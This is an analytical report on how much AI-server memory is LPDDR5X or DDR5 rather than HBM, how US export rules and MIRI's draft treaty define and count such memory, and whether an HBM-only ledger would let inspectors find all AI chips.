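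The article's publication in March 2026 suggests that the 2.5 billion GB is for 2027, but according to earlier reports Samsung had half of the orders for 2026. I think 2027 fits better, because 2.5 billion GB would be enough for about 1.6 million Vera CPUs at 1.5 TB each, and Nvidia only planned to begin production shipments in autumn 2026. Either way, 2.5 billion GB is about three-fifths of the 4.1 billion GB that 김 and 김 expected Vera to need in 2027.

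According to HANARO ETF, some memory makers are reluctant to expand SOCAMM production because yields and margins are low.

### What the industry totals leave out

The AI-server forecast by 김 and 김 includes one CPU for every two GPUs, so it leaves out racks that contain only CPUs. A thousand full Vera CPU Racks would add up to 0.4 billion GB. The forecast also omits accelerators that use LPDDR as their main memory. These matter less for now, since HUMAIN's plan for up to 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks would add only about 0.06 billion GB.

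DDR5 is a much larger omission. According to *2027년 추정치 상향 구간 진입* (2026), a Korean investment report, HBM and DDR5 server modules together account for about 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. Subtracting HBM's 9% leaves 42% for DDR5 modules, or about 19 billion GB. *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, gives a similar share for servers, 38%. Most of this memory probably goes into ordinary servers, and none of these sources gives a separate figure for AI servers.

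The number of accelerators gives a rough estimate of the DDR5 in their servers. If the other half of 2026's HBM, 2 billion GB, went into accelerators with 200 GB each, there would be 10 million accelerators. With 250 GB of DDR5 per accelerator, as in an H200 server, their servers would contain 2.5 billion GB of DDR5. Adding 2 billion GB of LPDDR would put about 53% of new AI memory outside HBM. This result depends heavily on the assumed 250 GB, and the actual amount varies because cloud companies design many of their own servers.

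All these industry figures measure a year's supply or demand, so they do not show how much memory was installed at the end of 2026. Servers from earlier years are still in use, and many pair H100 or H200 GPUs with DDR5. Some of the memory supplied in late 2026 was probably still in warehouses or unfinished servers.

### When AI servers could overtake phones

In November 2025, the research firm Counterpoint described Nvidia, as a buyer of LPDDR, as "a customer on the scale of a major smartphone maker" (quoted in Baptista, *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026*). Counterpoint called Nvidia's use of LPDDR a recent change, but Nvidia had chosen it for Grace years earlier, and only the volume had changed.

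김 and 김 expect Apple to need 2.97 billion GB of LPDDR for its phones in 2027 and Samsung 2.72 billion GB. If AI servers need about 4 billion GB that year, they will use more than either company's phones, but less than half of the 9.5 billion GB that all phones need.

The estimates above are compatible with TrendForce's forecast that AI servers could overtake smartphones as the largest LPDDR market between 2028 and 2030. If AI servers need 4 billion GB in 2027 and their demand doubles each year, they will overtake phones in 2029. With the published figure of 6 billion GB, the same growth rate would put them ahead in 2028. With the corrected figure of 1.3 billion GB, their demand would have to almost double every year for them to overtake phones by 2030.

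High prices could bring the date forward by reducing demand from phone makers. TrendForce's *AI Servers Absorbing LPDRAM Capacity, Signaling Tight Supply as the New Norm* (2026) forecasts continued high LPDDR prices and weaker consumer demand. But a shortage also limits how much LPDDR can go into AI servers.

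## What export rules and treaty proposals count

US export rules measure AI memory in two ways. One rule controls HBM according to its bandwidth per square millimetre. Another limits the combined bandwidth of the DRAM, which can include LPDDR5X, attached to an AI chip. Treaty proposals mostly count chips and computing power, and count HBM only as a supplement, if at all.

### The US control on HBM

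In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to the list of goods that need a licence for export to China and other countries under a US arms embargo (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). The rule's stated aim is to slow China's production of advanced AI chips.

The control covers HBM with a "'memory bandwidth density' greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter". The calculation is a simple division:

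memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in mm²

The area is the stack's or, if the stack sits inside a package, the package's. An HBM4 stack is a little over a centimetre on each side. If its area is about 140 mm², Samsung's version has a density of 2,995 ÷ 140 ≈ 21 GB/s per mm², about ten times the limit. LPDDR5X packages with 64 data pins typically measure 12 to 15 millimetres on each side, so at 76.8 GB/s their density is 0.3 to 0.5 GB/s per mm².

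If the bureau had instead limited the bandwidth of each stack, a chip designer could have used more, smaller stacks, each below the limit, at little extra cost. Under the density test, a manufacturer would have to slow an HBM4 stack to about 280 GB/s, less than a tenth of its normal speed, to avoid the control. Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 was above the density limit.

A manufacturer can't avoid the control by slightly changing the design and renaming it, because all DRAM chips above the limit count as HBM "regardless of whether they conform to the JEDEC standards".

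However, the control covers HBM only until someone packages it with a processor. The finished chip then counts as a processor and falls under separate limits on computing speed. A treaty that copied this wording would count HBM stacks on their way to a packaging plant but none of the HBM in existing servers. Qualcomm's AI250, which bonds memory and processor dies into one stack, would probably count as a processor too.

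US law already requires some companies to count HBM stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) lets companies from the US and allied countries send slower HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per mm², to packaging plants without an individual licence. If the plant belongs to a company from outside those countries, it has to send the finished chips back to the exporter. The exporter then checks that they contain as many HBM stacks as it shipped. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter has to resolve the difference before shipping more, or report it to the bureau within 60 days.

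### How the US measures finished AI chips

The limits on finished chips mainly use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip needs a licence to be exported to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips need one too, depending on their computing power per square millimetre of silicon.

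This test does not depend on memory type, so the US already controls accelerators that have no HBM. Intel's GPU D-series has a TPP of 1,300 × 8 = 10,400, based on its advertised 8-bit speed. Chip makers sometimes advertise speeds that rely on skipping zeros, which the TPP calculation does not allow. Even if that doubled Intel's figure, the card's TPP would still be 5,200.

In January 2026, the US added a memory test for chips sold to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence decisions for some chips. To qualify, a chip needs a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200, which has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X.

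A US tariff of 25% on certain AI chips also uses TPP and total DRAM bandwidth, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*.

### Whether the bandwidth limit covers LPDDR

The January 2026 rule does not name LPDDR, but its definition of "total DRAM bandwidth" is broad enough to cover it. The term means the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, "including copackaged DRAM ICs and non-copackaged DRAM ICs" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). The rule gives HBM as an example of memory in the same package as the processor and GDDR as an example of memory outside it. LPDDR5X attached directly to an accelerator belongs in the second group.

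The memory bandwidth limit applies to each chip, not to the whole card. The LPDDR5X on Qualcomm's AI200 card delivers about 7,400 GB/s in total, which is above the limit. If the card splits its memory evenly between two processors, each would have about 3,700 GB/s, which is below the limit.

A chip can also stay below the limit and have a very large amount of LPDDR5X:

| Memory | Devices that fit below 6,500 GB/s | Total capacity |
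|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stacks, 2,995 GB/s and 36 GB each | 2 | 72 GB |
| LPDDR5X packages, 76.8 GB/s and 16 GB each | 84 | 1,344 GB |

The rule does not limit memory capacity. Exporters must report how much DRAM is in the same package as the processor, but not how much is on the board around it.

Most of the LPDDR5X in Nvidia's AI servers falls outside the bandwidth limit as well. A GPU in a superchip reaches this memory through the CPU, over NVLink-C2C. The rule excludes DRAM that a chip accesses over a link already counted in its "interconnect bandwidth", a separate figure for the chip's connections to other hardware. For a Hopper GPU, the 900 GB/s link to Grace would therefore count towards interconnect bandwidth, and the 480 GB of LPDDR5X behind it would add nothing to the GPU's total DRAM bandwidth. Exporters must report the interconnect figure, but this rule sets no limit on it.

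If Nvidia put the CPU and GPU in one package, the link between them would no longer count as interconnect. The rule would then add the bandwidth to the GPU's DRAM total, because all bandwidth to DRAM has to be counted as either interconnect or DRAM bandwidth. Whether the same LPDDR5X counts towards the limit therefore depends on whether Nvidia packages the CPU with the GPU.

### MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

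*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. To enforce the ban, governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities.

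The draft applies to any group of AI chips with "computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so a group with more memory than that counts even if its processors are slow. MIRI included the memory threshold to make it harder to spread illegal training across many small groups of chips.

The draft doesn't define "accelerator memory". On Intel's D-series cards, LPDDR5X is the accelerator's main memory, so it should count. Three of the 480 GB cards together have 1,440 GB and would need monitoring. If only HBM counted, inspectors would have to rely on the limit on computing capacity, which it would take 25 cards to reach.

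How to count Grace Hopper's memory is less clear, because the LPDDR5X belongs to the CPU but the GPU can use it directly. If only the 96 GB of HBM per superchip counts, it takes 14 superchips to exceed 1,280 GB. If each superchip's 480 GB of LPDDR5X counts too, it takes three.

A broad reading could also cover small machines. Each of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers has 128 GB of LPDDR5X, shared by its CPU and GPU, so eleven of them in one room would have 1,408 GB. They would need monitoring if their processors count as AI chips and this shared memory counts as accelerator memory.

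The draft would also monitor AI chip production, starting with HBM and the processor dies. It does not name LPDDR, but it leaves "relevant hardware" to be defined in an annex, where the parties could add LPDDR5X modules.

Another provision might cover LPDDR5X sales. The draft defines advanced computer chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, and allows their sale to countries outside the agreement only with authorization and tracking. Modern DRAM uses finer processes than that. Read literally, the provision would cover LPDDR5X for phones as well as servers, but it would not restrict sales between countries that had joined.

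In its notes on the draft, MIRI describes HBM and other chip features as important for training, but less important than the number of operations per second.

### Other treaty and verification proposals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips from the factory onwards. It adopts the US export rules' definition of an AI chip, which was based on computing performance, performance per unit of silicon area, and whether the maker sells the chip for data centres. An accelerator with LPDDR5X therefore counts on the same terms as one with HBM.

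To check for forbidden training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep records of what their chips do. If inspectors can confirm enough of those records, they can show that the unconfirmed chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) would be too few for a large training run. The calculation does not include the amount of memory. Scher and Thiergart credit Baker and colleagues, whose work was still forthcoming in 2024, with progress on this method.

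Treaty proposals also give memory a role in verification. A secure processor attached to an AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, and inspectors could compare these with the work the data centre had declared. On a superchip, the optimizer states may be in LPDDR5X, so a snapshot of only the HBM could miss them. The method would therefore need access to both memories.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, is also based on computing power. None of these proposals uses HBM as its only measure.

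### Why "stacked memory" is a poor legal term

A treaty that bans or limits HBM by describing it as "stacked memory" could apply to the LPDDR5X in ordinary phones. LPDDR5X packages also contain several dies on top of one another, usually joined by thin wires along the edges. The packages on Micron's first SOCAMM had 16 dies each, as many as the tallest HBM4 stacks.

A definition that specifies "with through-silicon vias" would exclude most LPDDR5X but include some large DDR5 server modules, which use the same kind of vertical connection between dies. HBM has many more of these connections because it sends so many signals at once.

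The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines advanced DRAM to include any memory with "more than 3000 through-silicon vias per die", which should cover HBM but leave out modules with far fewer of these connections. The definition determines which memory factories face restrictions on equipment and help from Americans, but it does not control sales of the finished memory.

DRAM can also meet the definition with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. To calculate density, the December 2024 text divides the capacity of the whole package or stack by its area, so adding dies increases the density. An 8 GB LPDDR5X package holds 64 gigabits and would have to be larger than

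64 ÷ 0.20 = 320 mm²

to stay below the limit. Typical packages are much smaller, so this definition of advanced DRAM appears to cover LPDDR5X.

The limit is in gigabits, but the December 2024 note on calculating density mistakenly uses gigabytes for the package's capacity. Taken literally, the note would make the density one-eighth as high and put the same LPDDR5X package below the limit.

### HBM on an ordinary substrate

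In 2026, JEDEC published a standard for a new kind of HBM, SPHBM4 ("SP" stands for "standard package"). It had announced the plan in a December 2025 press release. SPHBM4 uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4 but has a different die at the bottom of the stack. This lets manufacturers mount it on an ordinary organic substrate, which has coarser wiring than the silicon base HBM4 usually needs.

The new bottom die combines the 2,048 data signals of HBM4 into 512 and sends them four times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives a range of 22.4 to 46 gigabits per second per signal. The maximum bandwidth is therefore

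512 × 46 ÷ 8 = 2,944 GB/s

which is close to that of Samsung's HBM4 stack. The slowest version would deliver 1,434 GB/s. A stack can hold up to 64 GB, with sixteen dies of 4 GB each, the same maximum as for HBM4.

SPHBM4 can also be up to 20 millimetres from the processor and takes up less of the processor's edge, so a chip designer could fit more stacks around each processor and increase its total memory. Tom's Hardware expects cost savings to be limited, because the DRAM dies are still expensive and the new bottom die is complex. The first products will probably run below the maximum speed.

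SPHBM4 shows how quickly a technical definition of HBM can go out of date. A treaty that defined HBM as memory on a silicon interposer, or as memory with at least 1,024 data signals, would not cover it. A treaty that cited only JESD270-4, JEDEC's standard for HBM4, would not cover it either, because SPHBM4 has its own standard, JESD330-4.

Inspectors who counted HBM only at plants that specialize in interposer packaging could miss SPHBM4 too. Counting the dies or finished stacks at the memory factories would still work. China's chip industry could benefit from SPHBM4's simpler packaging, but Tom's Hardware names Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the only companies able to make the HBM4 dies that SPHBM4 needs.

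### How the definitions apply to four kinds of memory

The table shows what each definition would cover. For the two measures that add up memory across a chip or group of chips, it shows how much one device would contribute.

| Definition or measure | HBM4 stack | SPHBM4 device | LPDDR5X package | SOCAMM2 module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory with through-silicon vias | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no |
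| Memory that meets JEDEC's HBM4 standard | Yes | No | No | No |
| US HBM control: more than 2 GB/s per mm² | Yes, about 21 | Almost certainly | No, 0.3 to 0.5 | No, about 0.1 |
| US definition of advanced DRAM, with density in gigabits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, its packages |
| US total DRAM bandwidth | 3.0 TB/s | 1.4 to 2.9 TB/s | 0.08 TB/s if attached directly to the AI chip | 0.15 TB/s if attached directly to the AI chip |
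| MIRI's accelerator memory | up to 64 GB (36 GB with twelve layers) | up to 64 GB | 8 or 16 GB, but unclear if attached to a CPU | up to 256 GB, but unclear if attached to a CPU |
| US processing performance (TPP) | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Whether the US HBM control covers SPHBM4 depends on the size of the package. At full speed, the package would have to be larger than 1,472 mm² to avoid the control, which is more than the area of a whole SOCAMM2 module. Even the slowest version would need more than 717 mm², about five times the area of an HBM4 stack.

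Of the definitions based on the memory itself, the US density test best separates HBM from LPDDR5X. It covers both kinds of HBM, and an LPDDR5X package would need at least four times its current bandwidth in the same area to reach the limit. But lowering the limit to cover the LPDDR5X in AI servers would also cover phone memory, because phones use packages with similar bandwidth densities. A treaty would have to identify the server memory another way, such as by the SOCAMM2 module or the processor it is attached to.

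## What an HBM-only count would catch and miss

Counting HBM to estimate how many AI chips exist would include the GPUs in Nvidia's superchips. These machines also have LPDDR5X, but the extra memory does not hide any chips because every GPU still has its own HBM. The count would miss Qualcomm's AI200 and Intel's GPU D-series, which have LPDDR5X and no HBM.

The estimate is a simple division:

number of chips = total HBM ÷ HBM per chip

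If a data centre has 11.52 petabytes of HBM, all of it on Rubin GPUs with 288 GB each, it has 40,000 GPUs. Doubling the LPDDR5X attached to the CPUs would not change this number.

The extra LPDDR5X can still make each chip more capable. Offloading data to it let a single GH200 train a model seven times as large as it could with HBM alone. For machines with both types of memory, an HBM-only count gives the right number of chips but may understate what they can do.

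Even for HBM, the total depends on when the count starts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before US restrictions took effect. A count that began with newly made HBM would miss the chips that contain those stacks.

### Why counting HBM could be enough

HBM provides about 97% of the memory bandwidth in a Vera Rubin rack, and chips without it are usually slower at generating text. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes two versions of its Ascend 950 that, according to TrendForce, have the same processor core but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT has 144 GB with 4 TB/s. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for prefill and the 950DT for training and text generation.

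Customers pay a lot for the faster memory. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) puts the price of a 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) and that of a 950PR card at more than 80,000 yuan. Part of the difference comes from China's HBM shortage, since buyers there often pay several times the price elsewhere. Still, few customers would pay three times as much if the cheaper card did the job equally well.

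Slower memory can also delay reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate text for every attempt at a task.

Chips without HBM are also a small part of world production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026 and thinks their memory is probably LPDDR or something similar. Each chip has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so together they equal about 380,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s that year. An HBM-only count that missed every 950PR would still cover about 98% of the two companies' combined computing power.

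However, a treaty has to cover the chips that could break its rules, even if they are a small share of the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. In its own examples, MIRI assumes that chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. A 950PR peaks at about 10¹⁵ such calculations per second, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in

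10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 2 million seconds, or 23 days

If Huawei's less mature software halved that speed, the run would still take less than seven weeks. A thousand chips are about 0.1% of the 950PRs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The small share of chips without HBM also reflects a market with no treaty that counts HBM. Companies that avoid HBM now do so because of its price or scarcity, and an HBM-only count would give some of them another reason to avoid it.

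### Why it could miss too much

More than half of the memory capacity in a Vera Rubin rack is outside HBM. That alone is a weak argument against an HBM-only count, because the LPDDR5X is installed alongside GPUs that carry HBM, and the count would still include those GPUs.

The argument is stronger for training, because large-batch training depends less on memory bandwidth than text generation does. At its peak 8-bit speed, a 950PR needs about 625 operations per byte of memory traffic to stay fully busy, compared with about 910 for a Rubin GPU. Its memory should therefore limit large-batch training no more than HBM does on a Rubin GPU.

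Supporters of an HBM-only count could reply that training also needs fast links between chips and good software. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. But poor software affects Ascend chips with HBM too, so it doesn't justify counting the 950DT and ignoring the 950PR.

GDDR7 is another alternative to HBM, alongside LPDDR. Epoch AI compares the 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which has the same 4-bit computing speed and gets the same 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth from GDDR7. An HBM-only count would miss this card too.

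A treaty that reduced HBM production could also increase the supply of other memory. Freed and colleagues describe how demand for HBM led memory makers to shift production away from standard DRAM, whose price rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Under a treaty, manufacturers could shift production back. A wafer yields about three times as many bits of other DRAM as of HBM, so each gigabyte of HBM they stopped making would free enough capacity for about three gigabytes of LPDDR5X or DDR5.

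### China is short of HBM but has plenty of LPDDR

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) describes a record year for Chinese memory companies, although none was making HBM in volume by late November. Their strength is in memory that an HBM-only count would miss.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the largest Chinese DRAM maker. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and used only about 5,000 of them (2%) for HBM. DDR and LPDDR brought in about 99% of its revenue that year. *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough* (Li, 2026) reports that CXMT has since begun mass-producing denser LPDDR5X with a new manufacturing process.

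Huawei would need only a small part of this supply. The 750,000 950PRs contain 96 million GB of memory in total. Wang and colleagues' market-share estimates imply that CXMT makes roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM bits, or about 4.5 billion GB in 2026. Supplying all the memory for the 950PRs would take about 2% of CXMT's output. Huawei could therefore get enough LPDDR for several times as many chips, and would probably run short of processor dies first.

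The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how much of Huawei's 2026 production an HBM-only count would miss if the 950PR has no HBM. The 750,000 chips other than the 950PR are 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, which Epoch AI assumes are a 96 GB version.

| Measure | All Huawei AI chips | 950PR only | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 750,000 | 50% |
| Computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | about 380,000 | 43% |
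| Memory capacity | about 182 million GB | 96 million GB | 53% |
| Memory bandwidth | about 3.9 million TB/s | 1.2 million TB/s | 31% |

These shares could be higher. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies supply the HBM for 240,000 of the 950DTs, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's account. Without those chips, 60% of Huawei's AI chips would have no HBM.

The 950PR's memory might count as HBM. Reuters reports that Huawei calls it a proprietary HBM technology, HiBL 1.0, but does not explain where or how it is made. Epoch AI considers LPDDR more likely, partly because an apparent photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. The memory could also be a custom design somewhere between HBM and LPDDR. Under the US density test, it would have to cover at least 1,600 ÷ 2 = 800 mm² to fall outside the definition of HBM. Inspectors would need to examine the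 chip, because Huawei's name for the memory does not settle whether it is HBM.

The gap may also be temporary. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that its later AI chips will use LPDDR. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use about a fifth of its wafers for HBM by the end of 2028, so an HBM-only count could then cover more of China's production. Huawei's entire 2026 output also has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

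That output is still far above the 16 H100s beyond which MIRI's draft would require monitoring. Huawei also made its plans with no HBM-only treaty in place, and such a treaty could give it a reason to change them.

### What an inspector would conclude at three sites

Suppose an inspector has a complete ledger of HBM, and the only other information they have about memory or chips is what a site's owner has declared. The table shows what the inspector would conclude about a Vera Rubin data centre of the size Nvidia describes, a standalone Vera CPU Rack, and a 200-megawatt site with only AI200 accelerators.

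| Site | HBM in the ledger | Inspector's conclusion | Memory missing from the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared Vera Rubin site | 11.5 PB | 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is correct | 15 to 30 PB of LPDDR5X |
| Vera CPU Rack | none | No AI chips, which is correct if CPUs do not count | 0.2 to 0.4 PB of LPDDR5X |
| AI200 site | none | No AI chips, which is wrong | about 60 PB of LPDDR5X |

An HBM-only count works well at a declared Vera Rubin site. The inspector cannot tell whether the site has 15 or 30 PB of LPDDR5X, which affects how many paused conversations it can store but makes little difference to the largest model it can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, the HBM alone can hold the weights, gradients and optimizer states of a model with 720 trillion parameters.

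The inspector cannot work out a country's computing power from its total gigabytes of HBM without knowing the type of chip. The HBM in 40,000 Rubin GPUs would be enough for 144,000 H100s with 80 GB each, but those H100s would have only about 40% of the Rubin GPUs' computing power. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's chips with Chinese-made HBM, and the ratio could reach nine by 2028.

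MIRI's draft would solve this problem by requiring owners to register the type and number of their AI chips. But it does not list CPU memory among the required details, so the uncertainty about LPDDR5X would remain.

An inspector counting only HBM would find none in a standalone Vera rack and conclude that the rack contains no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave CPUs out of their review of treaty enforcement, and say that further research is needed to establish whether CPUs could be used to break an agreement. On its own, a Vera rack would be a poor way to train an advanced model.

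The omission matters more if the rack runs reinforcement-learning environments for a GPU site, because an inspector who ignored the rack might underestimate how quickly the site could improve a model. But counting all DRAM by capacity would exaggerate the rack's importance. With 400 TB of LPDDR5X, it would count for more than five Vera Rubin NVL72s together, even though those have 360 GPUs.

Qualcomm (2025) announced HUMAIN's 200-megawatt project. If the project used only AI200 accelerators, which use LPDDR instead of HBM, it would have about 78,000 cards, with the combined memory bandwidth of about 30,000 Rubin GPUs. Qualcomm advertises that a single rack can run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. An inspector who relied on the HBM ledger would conclude that the site had no AI chips.

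Per megawatt, the AI200 site would have a little over a third of the Vera Rubin site's memory bandwidth. HBM is therefore better for fast text generation, but the AI200 site could still serve a very large number of users.

Missing the AI200s would matter immediately if the treaty limits how many copies of an advanced model anyone may run. If it restricts only training, missing them may be tolerable for now, because they lack the software for it. If the site held Intel's cards or Huawei's 950PRs, missing those could matter for training as well.

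### Three ways to count more than HBM

A treaty could count accelerators whatever memory they use, add up the memory bandwidth of each chip, or register SOCAMM2 modules. The table shows what each method would record at the same three sites. The module counts assume eight modules per Vera CPU.

| Method | Vera Rubin site | Vera CPU Rack | AI200 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators of every kind | 40,000 GPUs | nothing, unless CPUs count | about 78,000 cards |
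| Total memory bandwidth of accelerators | about 770 PB/s | nothing, unless CPUs count | about 580 PB/s |
| SOCAMM2 modules | 160,000 modules | 2,048 modules | nothing, if the memory is soldered |

Registering SOCAMM2 modules by their identification chips would show how much LPDDR5X a Vera Rubin site has, including any that the owner adds later. This would take considerable work, since Nvidia's reported order of 2.5 billion GB is about 13 million 192 GB modules.

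A register of SOCAMM modules would be limited mainly because manufacturers can still solder LPDDR to a board, as Nvidia did with Grace. The register would then record LPDDR in servers whose GPUs are already in the HBM count, and could miss accelerators that use LPDDR instead of HBM.

A count of LPDDR dies at the factory would include soldered memory, but phones use the same dies. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi planned to use CXMT's LPDDR5X in its premium phones, and that CXMT's LPDDR products had roughly 30% of the Chinese smartphone market. Inspectors would have to separate the memory for AI servers from a much larger supply for phones.

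Counting each accelerator's total memory bandwidth would treat HBM, LPDDR and GDDR alike, so inspectors would not have to decide whether Huawei's memory is HBM. But bandwidth is a poor guide to training ability. A 950DT would count for 2.5 times as much as a 950PR, although their processors are equally fast and their performance should differ much less in large-batch training.

MIRI's draft would also let inspectors limit the memory bandwidth of chips to allow inference while preventing large-scale training. This could have the wrong effect, because lower bandwidth usually slows text generation more than large-batch training. A limit on computing speed would suit that purpose better.

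Counting accelerators of every kind would close the most important gap. Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking AI chips from the factory onwards is probably more useful for international verification than monitoring data centre construction. They estimate that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make AI chips, which makes tracking the chips manageable.

It is difficult to decide which chips to include. MIRI writes that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so its draft relies on the combined computing power of a group of chips. A low limit could include graphics cards and desktop computers, while a high one could leave out small accelerators that are powerful in large numbers. Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI processors from those made for phones and PCs.

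I think a count of accelerators, weighted by computing power, is the best of these measures. It would include the AI200, Intel's card and the 950PR without depending on how companies describe their memory. An HBM ledger would still be a useful check, because the amount of HBM leaving factories should match the amount in the accelerators countries declare, after allowing for stocks and manufacturing losses.
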